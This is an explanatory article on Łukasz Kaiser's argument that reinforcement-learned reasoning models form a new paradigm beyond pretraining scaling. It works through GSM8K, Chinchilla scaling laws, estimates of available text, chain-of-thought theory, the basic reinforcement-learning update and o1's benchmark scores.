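# Lukasz Kaiser's view that reasoning models are a new paradigm beyond pretraining scaling

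## What does Kaiser claim, and how did the view form from 2021 to 2025?

Large language models are programs that learn to predict text, which lets them answer questions, write code and hold conversations. For several years, developers improved them mainly by making them larger and training them on more text. Łukasz Kaiser, a researcher who helped invent the design behind nearly all of these models, argues that there is now a second way to improve them, which is to train them to reason before they answer. He thinks the first method still works, but the supply of text is limited and each further gain costs more. He says reasoning models learn more from less data, and developers have only begun to scale them.

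Kaiser gave the fullest version of the argument in *Learning Powerful Models* (Kaiser, 2025), a talk for OpenAI in October 2025. He said of models that grow by adding layers that "it works. It goes up", and added that reaching 90% on a test of school mathematics that way would have been "extremely expensive". He called reasoning "still very early". He put the view more boldly in a later interview, which TeamDay summarized in *Lukasz Kaiser* (2025), listed on 19 December. According to that summary, he described reasoning as a new paradigm, so young that it is still on a very steep path upward. TeamDay goes further in its own commentary and says that the older kind of scaling has plateaued, which nothing in the October talk supports.

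Reasoning models also depend on pretraining, because developers cannot yet train them from scratch. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text, and Kaiser credits the years of scaling with supplying good starting points such as GPT-4. When a student in the audience asked whether the current approach of pretraining followed by reinforcement learning could get the field where it wants to go, he said that broadly it perhaps could, and that he expected the boundary between the two stages to become "more of a slider".

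### The terms, worked through one question

Kaiser uses problems like this one in the talk. Tom has eight balls and sells three. How many does he have left?

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This step is called *pretraining*, and it produces a *base model*. Given Tom's problem, a base model may well continue the text with "five", because its training text contained a lot of arithmetic, but if it answers at once, it can do very little computation to find the number. *Scaling* means predictably improving a model by adding parameters (its adjustable numbers), data or computation. A larger base model trained on more text would get more problems like Tom's right at the first word.

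The model can instead write out the steps first: "Tom starts with eight, he sells three, eight minus three is five." A *chain of thought* is the text a model generates for itself before it answers. A *reasoning model* is a language model that has learned to produce useful chains of thought through reinforcement learning. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model makes attempts, and training adjusts it towards those that earned a reward. Here the model would attempt Tom's problem many times, and the attempts that ended in "five" would earn the reward.

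That only works if there is a way to check whether an answer is right. Tom's problem is *verifiable data*, as is much of mathematics and code. Kaiser's example of unverifiable data is a joke in a bar, because no checker can determine whether it was funny to that audience on that evening.

*Test-time compute* is the computation a model uses while it answers. It grows if the model writes a page instead of a line on the problem about Tom's balls, or if it makes ten attempts and takes the most common answer. *Distillation* means training a smaller, cheaper model on a larger one's outputs, such as its written solutions to thousands of such problems. Distillation matters commercially because, as TeamDay reports from the interview, OpenAI has to balance training the largest possible models against making them cheap enough for more than 800 million users.

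Writers on reasoning models often use the phrase "second scaling axis" for both the computation used in reinforcement learning during training and test-time compute. *OpenAI o1*, a technical primer on the first reasoning model that OpenAI released, reports improvement from both. Lambert (2025) made the same pairing in a talk on the models that followed, *A Taxonomy for Next-Generation Reasoning Models*. A developer pays for the reinforcement learning once, but the longer answers cost money every time somebody asks a question. Kaiser usually says "paradigm", a broader term that also covers the training method and the kind of data. He uses it for the older approach too, describing adding layers as "the scaling paradigm that we had before".

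### Kaiser's work up to the reasoning models

Kaiser's background is in theoretical computer science. He took a doctorate at RWTH Aachen University in 2008, held a tenured post at Université Paris Diderot, where he worked on logic and automata theory, and joined Google in late 2013. There he and seven others co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The announcement of the October talk, OpenAI's *Learning Powerful Models*, links that paper to the reasoning models through his 2019 work on Atari games. In the Atari work, a program learned to predict how a game would unfold and practised on its own predictions, so that it needed less real play. According to TeamDay's profile page, *Lukasz Kaiser*, he moved to OpenAI in 2021 and worked there on the Codex programming models, GPT-4 and then o1. The profile says that he led the development of o1. OpenAI's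 biography says that he "co-invented" reasoning models, which is the safer description because a large team did the work.

It is unclear whether Kaiser still works at OpenAI. The company introduced him as a research scientist there in October 2025. The notes to a June 2026 episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, describe him as a former OpenAI researcher, but neither he nor the company appears to have announced a departure.

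### 2021: word problems and a later memory of them

In 2021 Kaiser and other OpenAI researchers published a paper on mathematical word problems, together with GSM8K, a test set of some 8,000 grade-school problems. Their method had a language model write many candidate solutions to a problem. A second model, the verifier, was trained to estimate whether a solution was correct, and it picked the candidate with the highest score. The method already relied on problems with checkable answers and on extra computation at the moment of answering, both of which became part of Kaiser's later view. But the paper did not use reinforcement learning to improve the first model's own chain of thought, so that model learned nothing from the verifier's choices.

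Four years later, in the October 2025 talk, Kaiser traced reasoning models back to this period. He recalled a check on GSM8K, made between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, in which scores rose with model size. But the projected curve called for models so large that all the text on the internet would not be enough to train them. The team looked for another way to make models more powerful, and "that's how we got to Reasoning Models". He also said that work on o1 began a few years before its release. These remarks place the start of OpenAI's work on reasoning before GPT-4's release in March 2023 and give it a partly economic motive.

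The account is plausible, and the 2021 paper confirms that there was interest in such problems at the time. But it is a recollection by someone who knows what happened later. The paper cannot show that anyone in 2021 had already decided that scaling alone was uneconomic, or had a model like o1 in mind.

### 2023: a decade of deep learning

Kaiser's public talks in 2023 had a different emphasis. The same abstract accompanied a talk announced on Meetup for 30 March, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out, and a keynote to a Danish audience on 9 November, ing.dk's *Deep Learning Decade* (2023). It describes how researchers in 2014 worried whether neural networks could perform certain tasks at all, and how many could hardly believe that one had translated English into German as well as the phrase-based systems then in use. Less than ten years later, according to the abstract, GPT-4 could translate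 between many languages without explicit training in translation, and it beat earlier specialised systems at almost every language task.

The abstract describes the success of pretraining. It mentions no shortage of data and no new paradigm, although it ends with a promise to discuss how the past decade can help researchers "decide what to focus on in the future". These omissions are weak evidence about what Kaiser believed, because a company researcher would be unlikely to describe unreleased work in a public abstract. Still, the abstract alone is not enough to date his public argument to these talks.

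### April 2024: fewer and better data points

The first public sign of Kaiser's later argument was his talk "Deep Learning Past and Future: What Comes After GPT?", given in April 2024 at a San Francisco meetup hosted by Pathway, a company that builds data tools for language models. According to Pathway's *The Future of Large Language Models by Lukasz Kaiser and Jan Chorowski* (2024), he granted that more data and computation give better results but warned that data would soon be scarce. The remedy in this summary is retrieval, fetching relevant documents and giving them to the model while it trains or answers. Future models would learn from fewer, higher-quality data points and draw on personal and organisational stores of knowledge. Pathway's second summary, *Future of LLMs*, also describes Kaiser moving from "more data, better results" towards efficiency.

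Both summaries come from a company with an interest in retrieval, and its chief technology officer spoke on that subject the same evening, so they may give retrieval more weight than Kaiser did. Pathway also notes that he mentioned an overlooked observation in the transformer paper about parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. This detail seems more characteristic of him. In October 2025 Kaiser explained that parsing interested him because transformers beat the older networks at it by a wide margin, even though it had far less training data than translation. If he was making the same point in April 2024, then five months before OpenAI released a reasoning model, he already thought that a more powerful model learns from less data.

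Retrieval was still part of the argument in 2025, but Kaiser now described it as something a model learns to do through reinforcement learning. In Pathway's 2024 account, engineers build a retrieval system around the model. Kaiser's example in the 2025 talk is the question of when the San Francisco zoo opens today. An ordinary language model would have to have memorised the hours, which may have changed since. A reasoning model can search the web in the middle of its chain of thought, read the page and extract the time. It needs only a few examples to learn this strategy, which then works for any zoo.

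### September 2024: the release of o1

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. Kaiser later called the announcement "this first post", but it is the company's statement rather than his own. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught it to use its chain of thought "in a highly data-efficient training process". In April, the hope of learning from less data had depended on better ways to choose and retrieve that data. OpenAI now tied that hope to a particular training method and to a product that people could try.

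The vocabulary dates from the same weeks, when the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reported that OpenAI was calling the new phase the "reasoning paradigm" and the old one the "pre-training paradigm". Its author doubted that the labels would last. The newsletter highlighted a graph from OpenAI's post showing o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rising in a nearly straight line as training computation increased. The computation scale was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation by about the same factor. OpenAI had found another predictable way to improve a model, but like pretraining, it required ever more computation for each gain.

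### October to December 2025: the general theory

In his October 2025 talk, Kaiser combined these pieces into a general account of progress in AI. His guiding question is whether machines can learn from less data. He observed that self-driving cars were by then common in San Francisco but could not take him over the bridge to Berkeley, whereas a person who had driven as much as those cars could drive anywhere in California. The problem is more acute in science. A mathematician may find only three or four papers about the object they are studying, and no number of old examples can replace thinking hard about those papers.

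Kaiser answers that learning from less data requires a "computationally more powerful model". Drawing on his training in automata theory, he defines this power as how much working space a model has, and how many operations it can carry out, for an input of *n* words. He also borrows an image of two circles from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. One circle holds the powerful models and the other holds the models that people know how to train. Researchers once thought the circles barely overlapped, and progress consists in pushing them together. Kaiser compares three kinds of model in these terms, beginning with the recurrent neural network, the leading design before the transformer. It reads a text word by word and carries forward a single fixed-size summary.

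| | Recurrent network | Transformer | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working space | Constant | Grows with *n* | Grows with the chain of thought, whose length the model sets |
| Operations | Proportional to *n* | Proportional to *n*² | Proportional to the square of the chain's length |
| Parallel computation | Poor | Good, at least in training | Poor, since tokens come one after another |
| Starting point | Random weights | Random weights | A pretrained model |
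| Data it can learn from | Any | Any | Verifiable data only |

The first two rows give the case for reasoning models. A transformer that answers immediately has only the workspace its input text provides, while a reasoning model can keep extending its workspace before it answers, within limits set by memory and cost. The other three rows list the drawbacks, and Kaiser considers the last one the main obstacle. As evidence that the extra power helps, he cites the jump in competition mathematics from GPT-4 to o1 after training on a set of mathematics and coding problems that was tiny compared with the internet.

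When a listener asked about learnability in the framework, Kaiser acknowledged that it is "far less precise" than computational power, which has a mathematical definition. Researchers know that a model is learnable mostly because they tried it and it worked. Kaiser's comparison supports the phrase "less data" only for the added reinforcement learning stage. That stage may use few problems, but the model has already been pretrained on most of the internet.

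Interviews dated to the last weeks of 2025 added a forecast, but those dates are uncertain. *The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google* (2025), a video listing, is dated 23 December, but reports of the same content were circulating by mid-November, so the recording is probably older. Its topics also overlap heavily with those in TeamDay's summary of 19 December. Both include Kaiser's dislike of the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), the possibility of an "AI winter" in which progress and funding dry up, and graphics chips and energy as the bottleneck. The two pages may well describe the same conversation, so counting them as two separate statements of the view would be a mistake.

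According to TeamDay, Kaiser expected no such winter and thought that more computation and better research methods, applied to reasoning, could bring a very sharp improvement within a year or two. He also named chips and energy as the ultimate bottleneck, which TeamDay takes to mean that ideas are not the constraint. That reading is hard to reconcile with the October talk. When asked there about the biggest bottlenecks, Kaiser listed reasoning on data that no checker can verify, running more of the reasoning in parallel, and the limited amount of text a model can hold at once. He said there were many good ideas for how models might learn to reason, and that nobody yet knew which was best.

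## Why does Kaiser think larger pretraining runs are not enough?

Kaiser doubts that larger pretraining runs are enough because of the limited supply of text and the price of each further gain. Outsiders can check the argument about supply against published scaling laws, but the argument about price depends more on Kaiser's own judgement.

### Larger models need more text

Researchers track pretraining by its *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data or computation. Doubling the parameters lowers it by about 5%. They also found that larger models learned more from each example, and estimated that a model eight times larger needed only about five times the data. Kaiser refers to this work in the October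 2025 talk when he recalls the early hope that models with more layers would "actually need less training data".

He adds that later research corrected it. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Given ten times the computation, Kaplan's team would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann's team would multiply both by about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored 67.6% on a broad exam of academic subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher.

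Hoffmann's team traced the disagreement partly to the schedule that makes adjustments to a model smaller as training goes on. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run. A model measured partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule was set to end at that point, so short runs looked less useful than they were. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also points to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They left out the ones that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model.

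Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that shows why extra layers cannot make up for missing text:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. If the amount of text stops growing, making the model larger does not reduce the third term.

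Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, so on a fixed compute budget a developer can raise *N* only by lowering *D*. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best balance between the two from this constraint. Because α and β are nearly equal, at about 0.35, the best ratio stays close to 20 tokens per parameter at any scale. Kaiser said that data must grow in proportion to parameters, "maybe a tiny bit less", but in Hoffmann's three ways of fitting the results, data grows as fast as parameters or slightly faster.

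### How much text there is

By Hoffmann's projections, a model with one trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion would need about 216 trillion. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated how much public text written by people exists. They multiplied the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index by the average amount of text on a page, which gave about 510 trillion tokens. They judged that only 10% to 40% of web text was good enough to train on after duplicates were removed, but developers can still gain from training on the same text several times. With both adjustments, the effective stock came to about 300 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI, the institute behind the estimate, gives a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

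The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if this growth continued, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. By these figures, Kaiser exaggerates when he says the models behind ChatGPT trained on "almost all of the internet". Ten trillion tokens is about 2% of the indexed web, and at most about a fifth of the part worth using. The shortage was a few years off, but it still matters to a company planning models several generations ahead.

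### The 2021 paper on word problems

Kaiser's main example of the limits of scaling comes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems he helped publish in 2021. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had people write 8,500 problems and kept 1,000 for testing (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all.

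The team began by *fine-tuning* GPT-3 models of several sizes, which means training them further on a small set of examples, in this case the worked solutions. Each model had a calculator for the arithmetic and one attempt at each test problem. The model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems. The largest, with 175 billion, solved about 35%, according to a table in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022). When the team had the 6-billion model answer without writing out any steps, its score fell to 5.2%, a drop slightly larger than the gain from using a model 29 times the size.

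Cobbe and colleagues then assumed that the score would keep rising by the same amount for every tenfold increase in model size. On that assumption, a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3. Adding training problems looked like a poor alternative, since the largest model would probably have needed at least 100 times as many.

Their solution was the verifier, the second model that picks the best of many attempts. To train it, the team had a fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each training problem and marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. The verifier then chose among 100 new solutions to each test problem. With the verifier, the 6-billion-parameter model slightly outscored the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain about equal to that from a 30-fold increase in size. OpenAI reported that its best system scored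 55% on a set of problems on which a small group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

The verifier did not help when there were few training problems, and it could give a high score to a solution that reached the right number through bad reasoning. Scores also began to fall once the first model wrote more than 400 solutions, which the team attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. Although the smaller model took much less computation to train, writing and checking 100 solutions with two 6-billion-parameter models takes roughly seven times as much computation as writing one answer with the 175-billion-parameter model.

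### What a score of 60% would have taken

In the October talk, Kaiser recalled a curve on which models had reached about 35% and would need "hundreds of trillions of parameters" to reach 60%. The 35% matches the 2021 results. The paper gives no model size for 60%, but its scores are enough to calculate one.

Going from 6 billion to 175 billion parameters raised the score by 14.4 points, or about 9.8 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, going from 35% to 60% would take a model about 350 times larger than GPT-3, with roughly 61 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would need 1.2 quadrillion tokens, four times the estimated stock of text. Training would take 6 × 61 trillion × 1.2 quadrillion operations, or about 4.5 × 10²⁹, nearly 800,000 times as many as Gopher.

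| Target on GSM8K | Parameters | Tokens, at 20 per parameter | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, from the reported scores | 61 trillion | 1.2 quadrillion | 4.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 60%, if GPT-3 had scored 33% instead of 35% | 270 trillion | 5.4 quadrillion | 8.8 × 10³⁰ |
| 80%, from the paper's own estimate | 10 quadrillion | 200 quadrillion | 1.2 × 10³⁴ |

As the second row shows, if the largest model had scored only two points lower, the answer would have more than quadrupled and fallen within Kaiser's "hundreds of trillions". His figure is therefore a fair recollection of the projection, but it is not a measurement.

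His remark that the internet held too little text for such a model is harder to date to 2021. Under Kaplan's rule, still accepted when the paper came out, a model of 61 trillion parameters would have needed only about 23 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the estimated stock. There would be too little text only under Hoffmann's correction, published five months later. Unless OpenAI had already found the new ratio, Kaiser's story probably combines what the team knew in 2021 with what the field learned in 2022.

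The projection also failed as a forecast. Cobbe and colleagues had themselves called it naive. It extends a line from a few models to sizes hundreds of times larger, but a percentage score cannot rise in a straight line forever. It holds everything except model size constant, including the training text and the way the model answers.

Those other things soon changed. The 2022 table lists a newer OpenAI model, also with 175 billion parameters, that solved 60.8% when it wrote out its steps and 78.0% when researchers took the most common of several answers. An earlier model of the same size, prompted in the same way, had solved 13.8%. So within about a year a model had passed 60% with no increase in size. *TinyGSM* (2023) describes much smaller models that passed 80% after training on solutions written by GPT-3.5-turbo, with a verifier to choose among their attempts. *Generative Verifiers* (2024)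 describes a verifier that wrote out its own reasoning and raised the score of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro from 73% to 93.4%.

These results support Kaiser's broader point that adding layers was an extremely inefficient way to improve at arithmetic. They do not show that reinforcement learning was the only alternative, because models had already passed the projected scores with better training data, written-out steps and repeated attempts.

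### The price of a larger model

Kaiser made the argument about price in November 2025 on the MAD Podcast, an interview show about data and AI. He said that loss still falls predictably as computation grows, but that pretraining is now on the upper part of an S-curve. An S-curve describes a technology that improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as each advance takes more effort.

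Kaplan's figures show how both statements can be true, even though a trend that continues predictably has not levelled off. In their fits, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 11%. The trend holds, but the second improvement takes ten times as much computation as the first. The S-curve must then describe what developers get for their money, which is much harder for an outsider to check than the loss.

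Larger models cost more to run as well as to train. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, so a model ten times larger costs about ten times as much to run. OpenAI pays that difference on every answer, which is why Kaiser argued that a mass audience favours small models. Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, developers now train small models on far more text than this ratio implies because small models are cheaper to run. This saves money but uses up text faster, which makes the shortage of data worse.

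Distillation is another way to get a good small model, but Kaiser pointed out that somebody still has to train the large one. The small models in *TinyGSM*, for example, learned from solutions written by GPT-3.5-turbo, which solved only 77.4% of the test problems itself. That seemed to be the highest score a model trained on its solutions could reach, and the small models needed a verifier to exceed it. So serving costs explain why the model most people use is small, but they are no reason for a company to stop training large ones.

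### Whether pretraining still pays

Kaiser also said on the podcast that pretraining still used the most GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, which suggests that the method had not stopped working. But in an interview published on 25 November 2025, Ilya Sutskever said that companies now "spend more compute on RL than on pre-training", though he was going by "what people say on Twitter" (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). Kaiser was working at OpenAI, so his account is the better evidence, at least for that company.

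OpenAI has since published measurements directly relevant to the S-curve. They show how well the base models of 13 systems since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that was kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the same data as confirmation from inside a leading laboratory that pretraining had not levelled off.

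The slow decline before 2026 fits Kaiser's description, but the acceleration began within about three months of the podcast, which is strong evidence against the S-curve as a forecast. The series is weaker evidence about cost, because it covers only one kind of text and plots loss against date rather than spending. The acceleration would be consistent with everything Kaiser said about cost if OpenAI simply spent much more on each model, but if it found a better method, pretraining had more room to improve than he thought.

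Other work from 2026 shows that better methods were available. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public training sets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used a tiny fraction of the computation used for Gopher, so the figures may not hold for large models. But they suggest that counting tokens overstates the shortage, because developers have kept finding ways to get more out of each token. The coding company Magic reported a similar gain at larger scale in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Its base model matched that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times less computation.

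In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) challenge the link between model size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann's experiments never used the same text twice. Vegesna's team repeated a fixed amount of text many times, adjusted the training settings to prevent memorisation and combined the predictions of several models. Under these conditions, the best total size kept growing with computation, and the loss kept falling. For 5 trillion tokens, Hoffmann's ratio gives a model of 250 billion parameters. Vegesna's team extrapolates to a total about 7,000 times as large, given 10²⁹ operations.

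If this holds at such sizes, larger models can learn more from the same text, as Kaplan's team had hoped in 2020. Kaiser's argument would then depend on the cost of computation rather than the supply of text, because 10²⁹ operations is more than 170,000 times the computation that trained Gopher.

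## How can a reasoning model improve without more pretraining?

A reasoning model can improve without reading more text because of its chain of thought. Each reasoning token it generates while answering gives it more computation to work with. During training, it learns from its own attempts at a problem, so a developer needs to supply only the problem and a way to check the answer.

In the October 2025 talk, Kaiser said that progress comes from making more powerful models learnable, a framework that covers both effects. He warned that it is so simple that "it's not fully true". He also recalled that theory once seemed to rule out such progress, because researchers could prove that a very powerful model would either memorise its training data or be almost impossible to train.

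### What a longer chain of thought adds

In Kaiser's comparison, a transformer's memory grows with the number of tokens in the prompt, *n*, and its operations grow with *n*², because its *attention* step compares each token with all the earlier ones. If the model generates *T* tokens of thought before it answers, memory grows with *n* + *T* and operations with (*n* + *T*)².

The table shows this calculation for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a chain of 9,000. The assumed model has the dimensions of GPT-3, with 96 layers and 12,288 numbers representing each token, although GPT-3 itself could not handle a text this long.

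| | Immediate answer | After 9,000 tokens of thought | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens held in memory | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times |
| Memory for those tokens | 4.7 gigabytes | 47 gigabytes | 10 times |
| Attention operations | 2.4 × 10¹² | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 100 times |
| All operations | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 10.6 times |
| Layers run one after another | 96 | About 864,000 | About 9,000 times |

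Attention work grows a hundredfold, but total computation grows only about elevenfold. At these lengths, most of the work is multiplying each token by the model's parameters, which takes the same computation per token at any length. In this model, attention would take as much computation as those multiplications only at about 150,000 tokens. Kaiser is right that computation can grow with the square of the chain's length, but for a moderately long chain it grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

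The last row matters most for reasoning. A model that answers immediately does so after 96 layers of computation, even if the prompt is very long. A model that first generates 9,000 tokens goes through those layers about 9,000 times, and each pass can build on the result of the one before. Chips cannot run these passes in parallel, so reasoning models are slow. Kaiser showed a model that worked for 23 minutes on a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

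### What mathematicians have proved

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone repeatedly swaps pairs of cups. To follow the ball, you only need to remember where it is and update that after each swap. But a transformer that answers immediately has a fixed number of layers, while the list of swaps can be any length. Earlier proofs show that, if a standard conjecture about computational complexity holds, no choice of parameters lets such a transformer solve every problem of this kind at every length.

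*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a chain of thought removes this limit. The model can write down the ball's position after each swap and read it back before the next one. More generally, the paper proved that *t* tokens of thought are enough to imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

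How much this helps depends on the length of the chain. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain that grows with the logarithm of the input's length would have about ten tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where that helps. A chain about as long as the input is enough to follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups. If the chain's length is roughly the square of the input's, or a million tokens here, a transformer can work out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time, a class known as P.

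According to the literature review in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues showed that a chain of thought lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need more and more layers. This is the theoretical result closest to Kaiser's contrast between reasoning and "more layers".

These results support Kaiser's claim about power but complicate his ranking of the three kinds of model. He ranks the transformer above the recurrent network because the transformer has more memory and performs more operations. Yet the cups problem suits a recurrent network, which reads the swaps one at a time and has to store only a position. The transformer's design removes this long series of dependent steps so that training can run faster and in parallel, and a chain of thought restores it.

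The proofs also don't address the learnable half of the framework, because they show that suitable parameters exist but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard design in their constructions, and they concede that the longest chains would probably be impractical to run on a large model.

### How the training works

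Developers pretrain a base model by *gradient descent*. They calculate how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjust all the parameters in the direction that lowers it. This works because the training text contains the correct next token, and a slight change in a parameter slightly changes the probability the model gives to that token.

A chain of thought interrupts this calculation because the model chooses each word by a random draw from its probabilities. A tiny change in a parameter either leaves the drawn word the same or replaces it with a different one, so the calculation can't be carried smoothly from the final answer back through the draw. As Kaiser put it, the process is "not fully differentiable". There is also no text that gives the correct next word, because many different chains can lead to the right answer.

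Reinforcement learning gets around this by having the model try many chains and making the successful ones more likely. Take the problem about Tom's eight balls. The base model writes ten solutions, and a checker compares each final answer with "five". Suppose six are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other four earn 0. In the simplest method, the training program then adjusts the parameters in this direction:

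average of (*R* − *b*) × ∇ log *p*(*c*)

Here *c* is one chain with its answer, *p*(*c*) is the probability the model gives to that chain, and *R* is its reward. ∇ log *p*(*c*) is the direction of parameter change that raises log *p*(*c*) fastest, and *b* is the average reward, here 0.6. Each correct chain gets a weight of +0.4 and becomes more likely, and each wrong one gets −0.6 and becomes less likely. Gradient descent works again because the words are already drawn and their probability changes smoothly with the parameters. The adjusted model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats over many problems. OpenAI has not published the algorithm behind o1, but Kaiser described the same principle of reinforcing the chains that led to correct answers.

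The method gives every token in a chain the same credit, so a pointless detour gets as much credit as the decisive step, and so does a mistake that happened to lead to the right number. Kaiser said researchers still have to work out how to "push credit around".

The formula also shows why training has to start from a good base model. If all ten attempts fail, *R* − *b* is zero for each and the model learns nothing. A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If it succeeds once in a million tries, that chance falls to about one in 16,000. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, made a related point about using reasoning models in an interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He said that pretrained models need "a certain level of capability" before extra thinking really helps them.

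In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the first results that convinced him this training would scale came in mid-2023. He describes the project as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought", which implies that pretraining had already supplied much of what the models needed. According to OpenAI, o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and switch approaches when one wasn't working. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that models develop such strategies "spontaneously" when they train on problems with checkable answers. By the end of 2025, he considered this kind of training a standard stage in building a language model.

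### Why tools fit in

Reinforcement learning does not require every step between the parameters and the answer to be differentiable, so a chain of thought can also include calls to outside programs. The model writes a search query, a search engine runs it, and the results are added to the model's context as text. Training can reward the final answer without using any information about how the search engine works.

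Kaiser gave the example of the San Francisco zoo's opening hours, which a reasoning model can look up instead of memorising. To learn this, the model needs practice questions with known answers, including awkward cases. Kaiser mentioned a website in another language and a search the model has to repeat because the first attempt found nothing.

The opening-hours example is good evidence that tools help, but weaker evidence that a model learns more from each example. Someone still has to publish the hours, and the model reads them when it answers instead of during pretraining. Looking things up would not help a driver on an unfamiliar road, or a mathematician whose question nobody has answered yet.

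### What o1 scored

As evidence that the training works, Kaiser cited scores on AIME, a hard exam for American high-school students. He said GPT-4o scored about 13% and GPT-4 about the same, while o1-preview scored 56% and o1 scored 83%. The figures for GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 match those in the appendix to OpenAI's announcement of o1, where each model answered every question 64 times and its most common answer counted.

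| AIME 2024 | One answer | Majority vote of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

Kaiser compared the two models on the same basis, and without voting, o1's lead over GPT-4o falls only from 70 points to 65. But people who use a model usually get one answer, so o1's single-answer score of 74% is a better guide to what they would see. OpenAI's main text gives GPT-4o's average as 12%, which matches neither its single-answer score nor its score with voting. The text also reports 93% for o1 when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts, much as the verifier had done in the 2021 work on word problems.

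The gains were smaller in some other subjects. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, o1's single-answer score was 33 points higher than GPT-4o's in physics but less than 8 points higher in biology. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, o1 scored 90.8% and GPT-4o scored 88.0%. People who compared answers to open-ended questions strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. The improvement was greatest on questions that take many steps to answer, which fits Kaiser's explanation.

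It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Irpan (2024) noted in *Late o1 Thoughts* that outsiders widely believed o1 was GPT-4o with further training, but that OpenAI had not confirmed it. If o1 started from a better base model than GPT-4o, part of the improvement came from pretraining.

### The two curves

OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's single-answer accuracy on AIME, both with computation on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rises with the computation used for reinforcement learning in one graph, which The Algorithmic Bridge highlighted, and rises similarly with the computation used to answer in the other.

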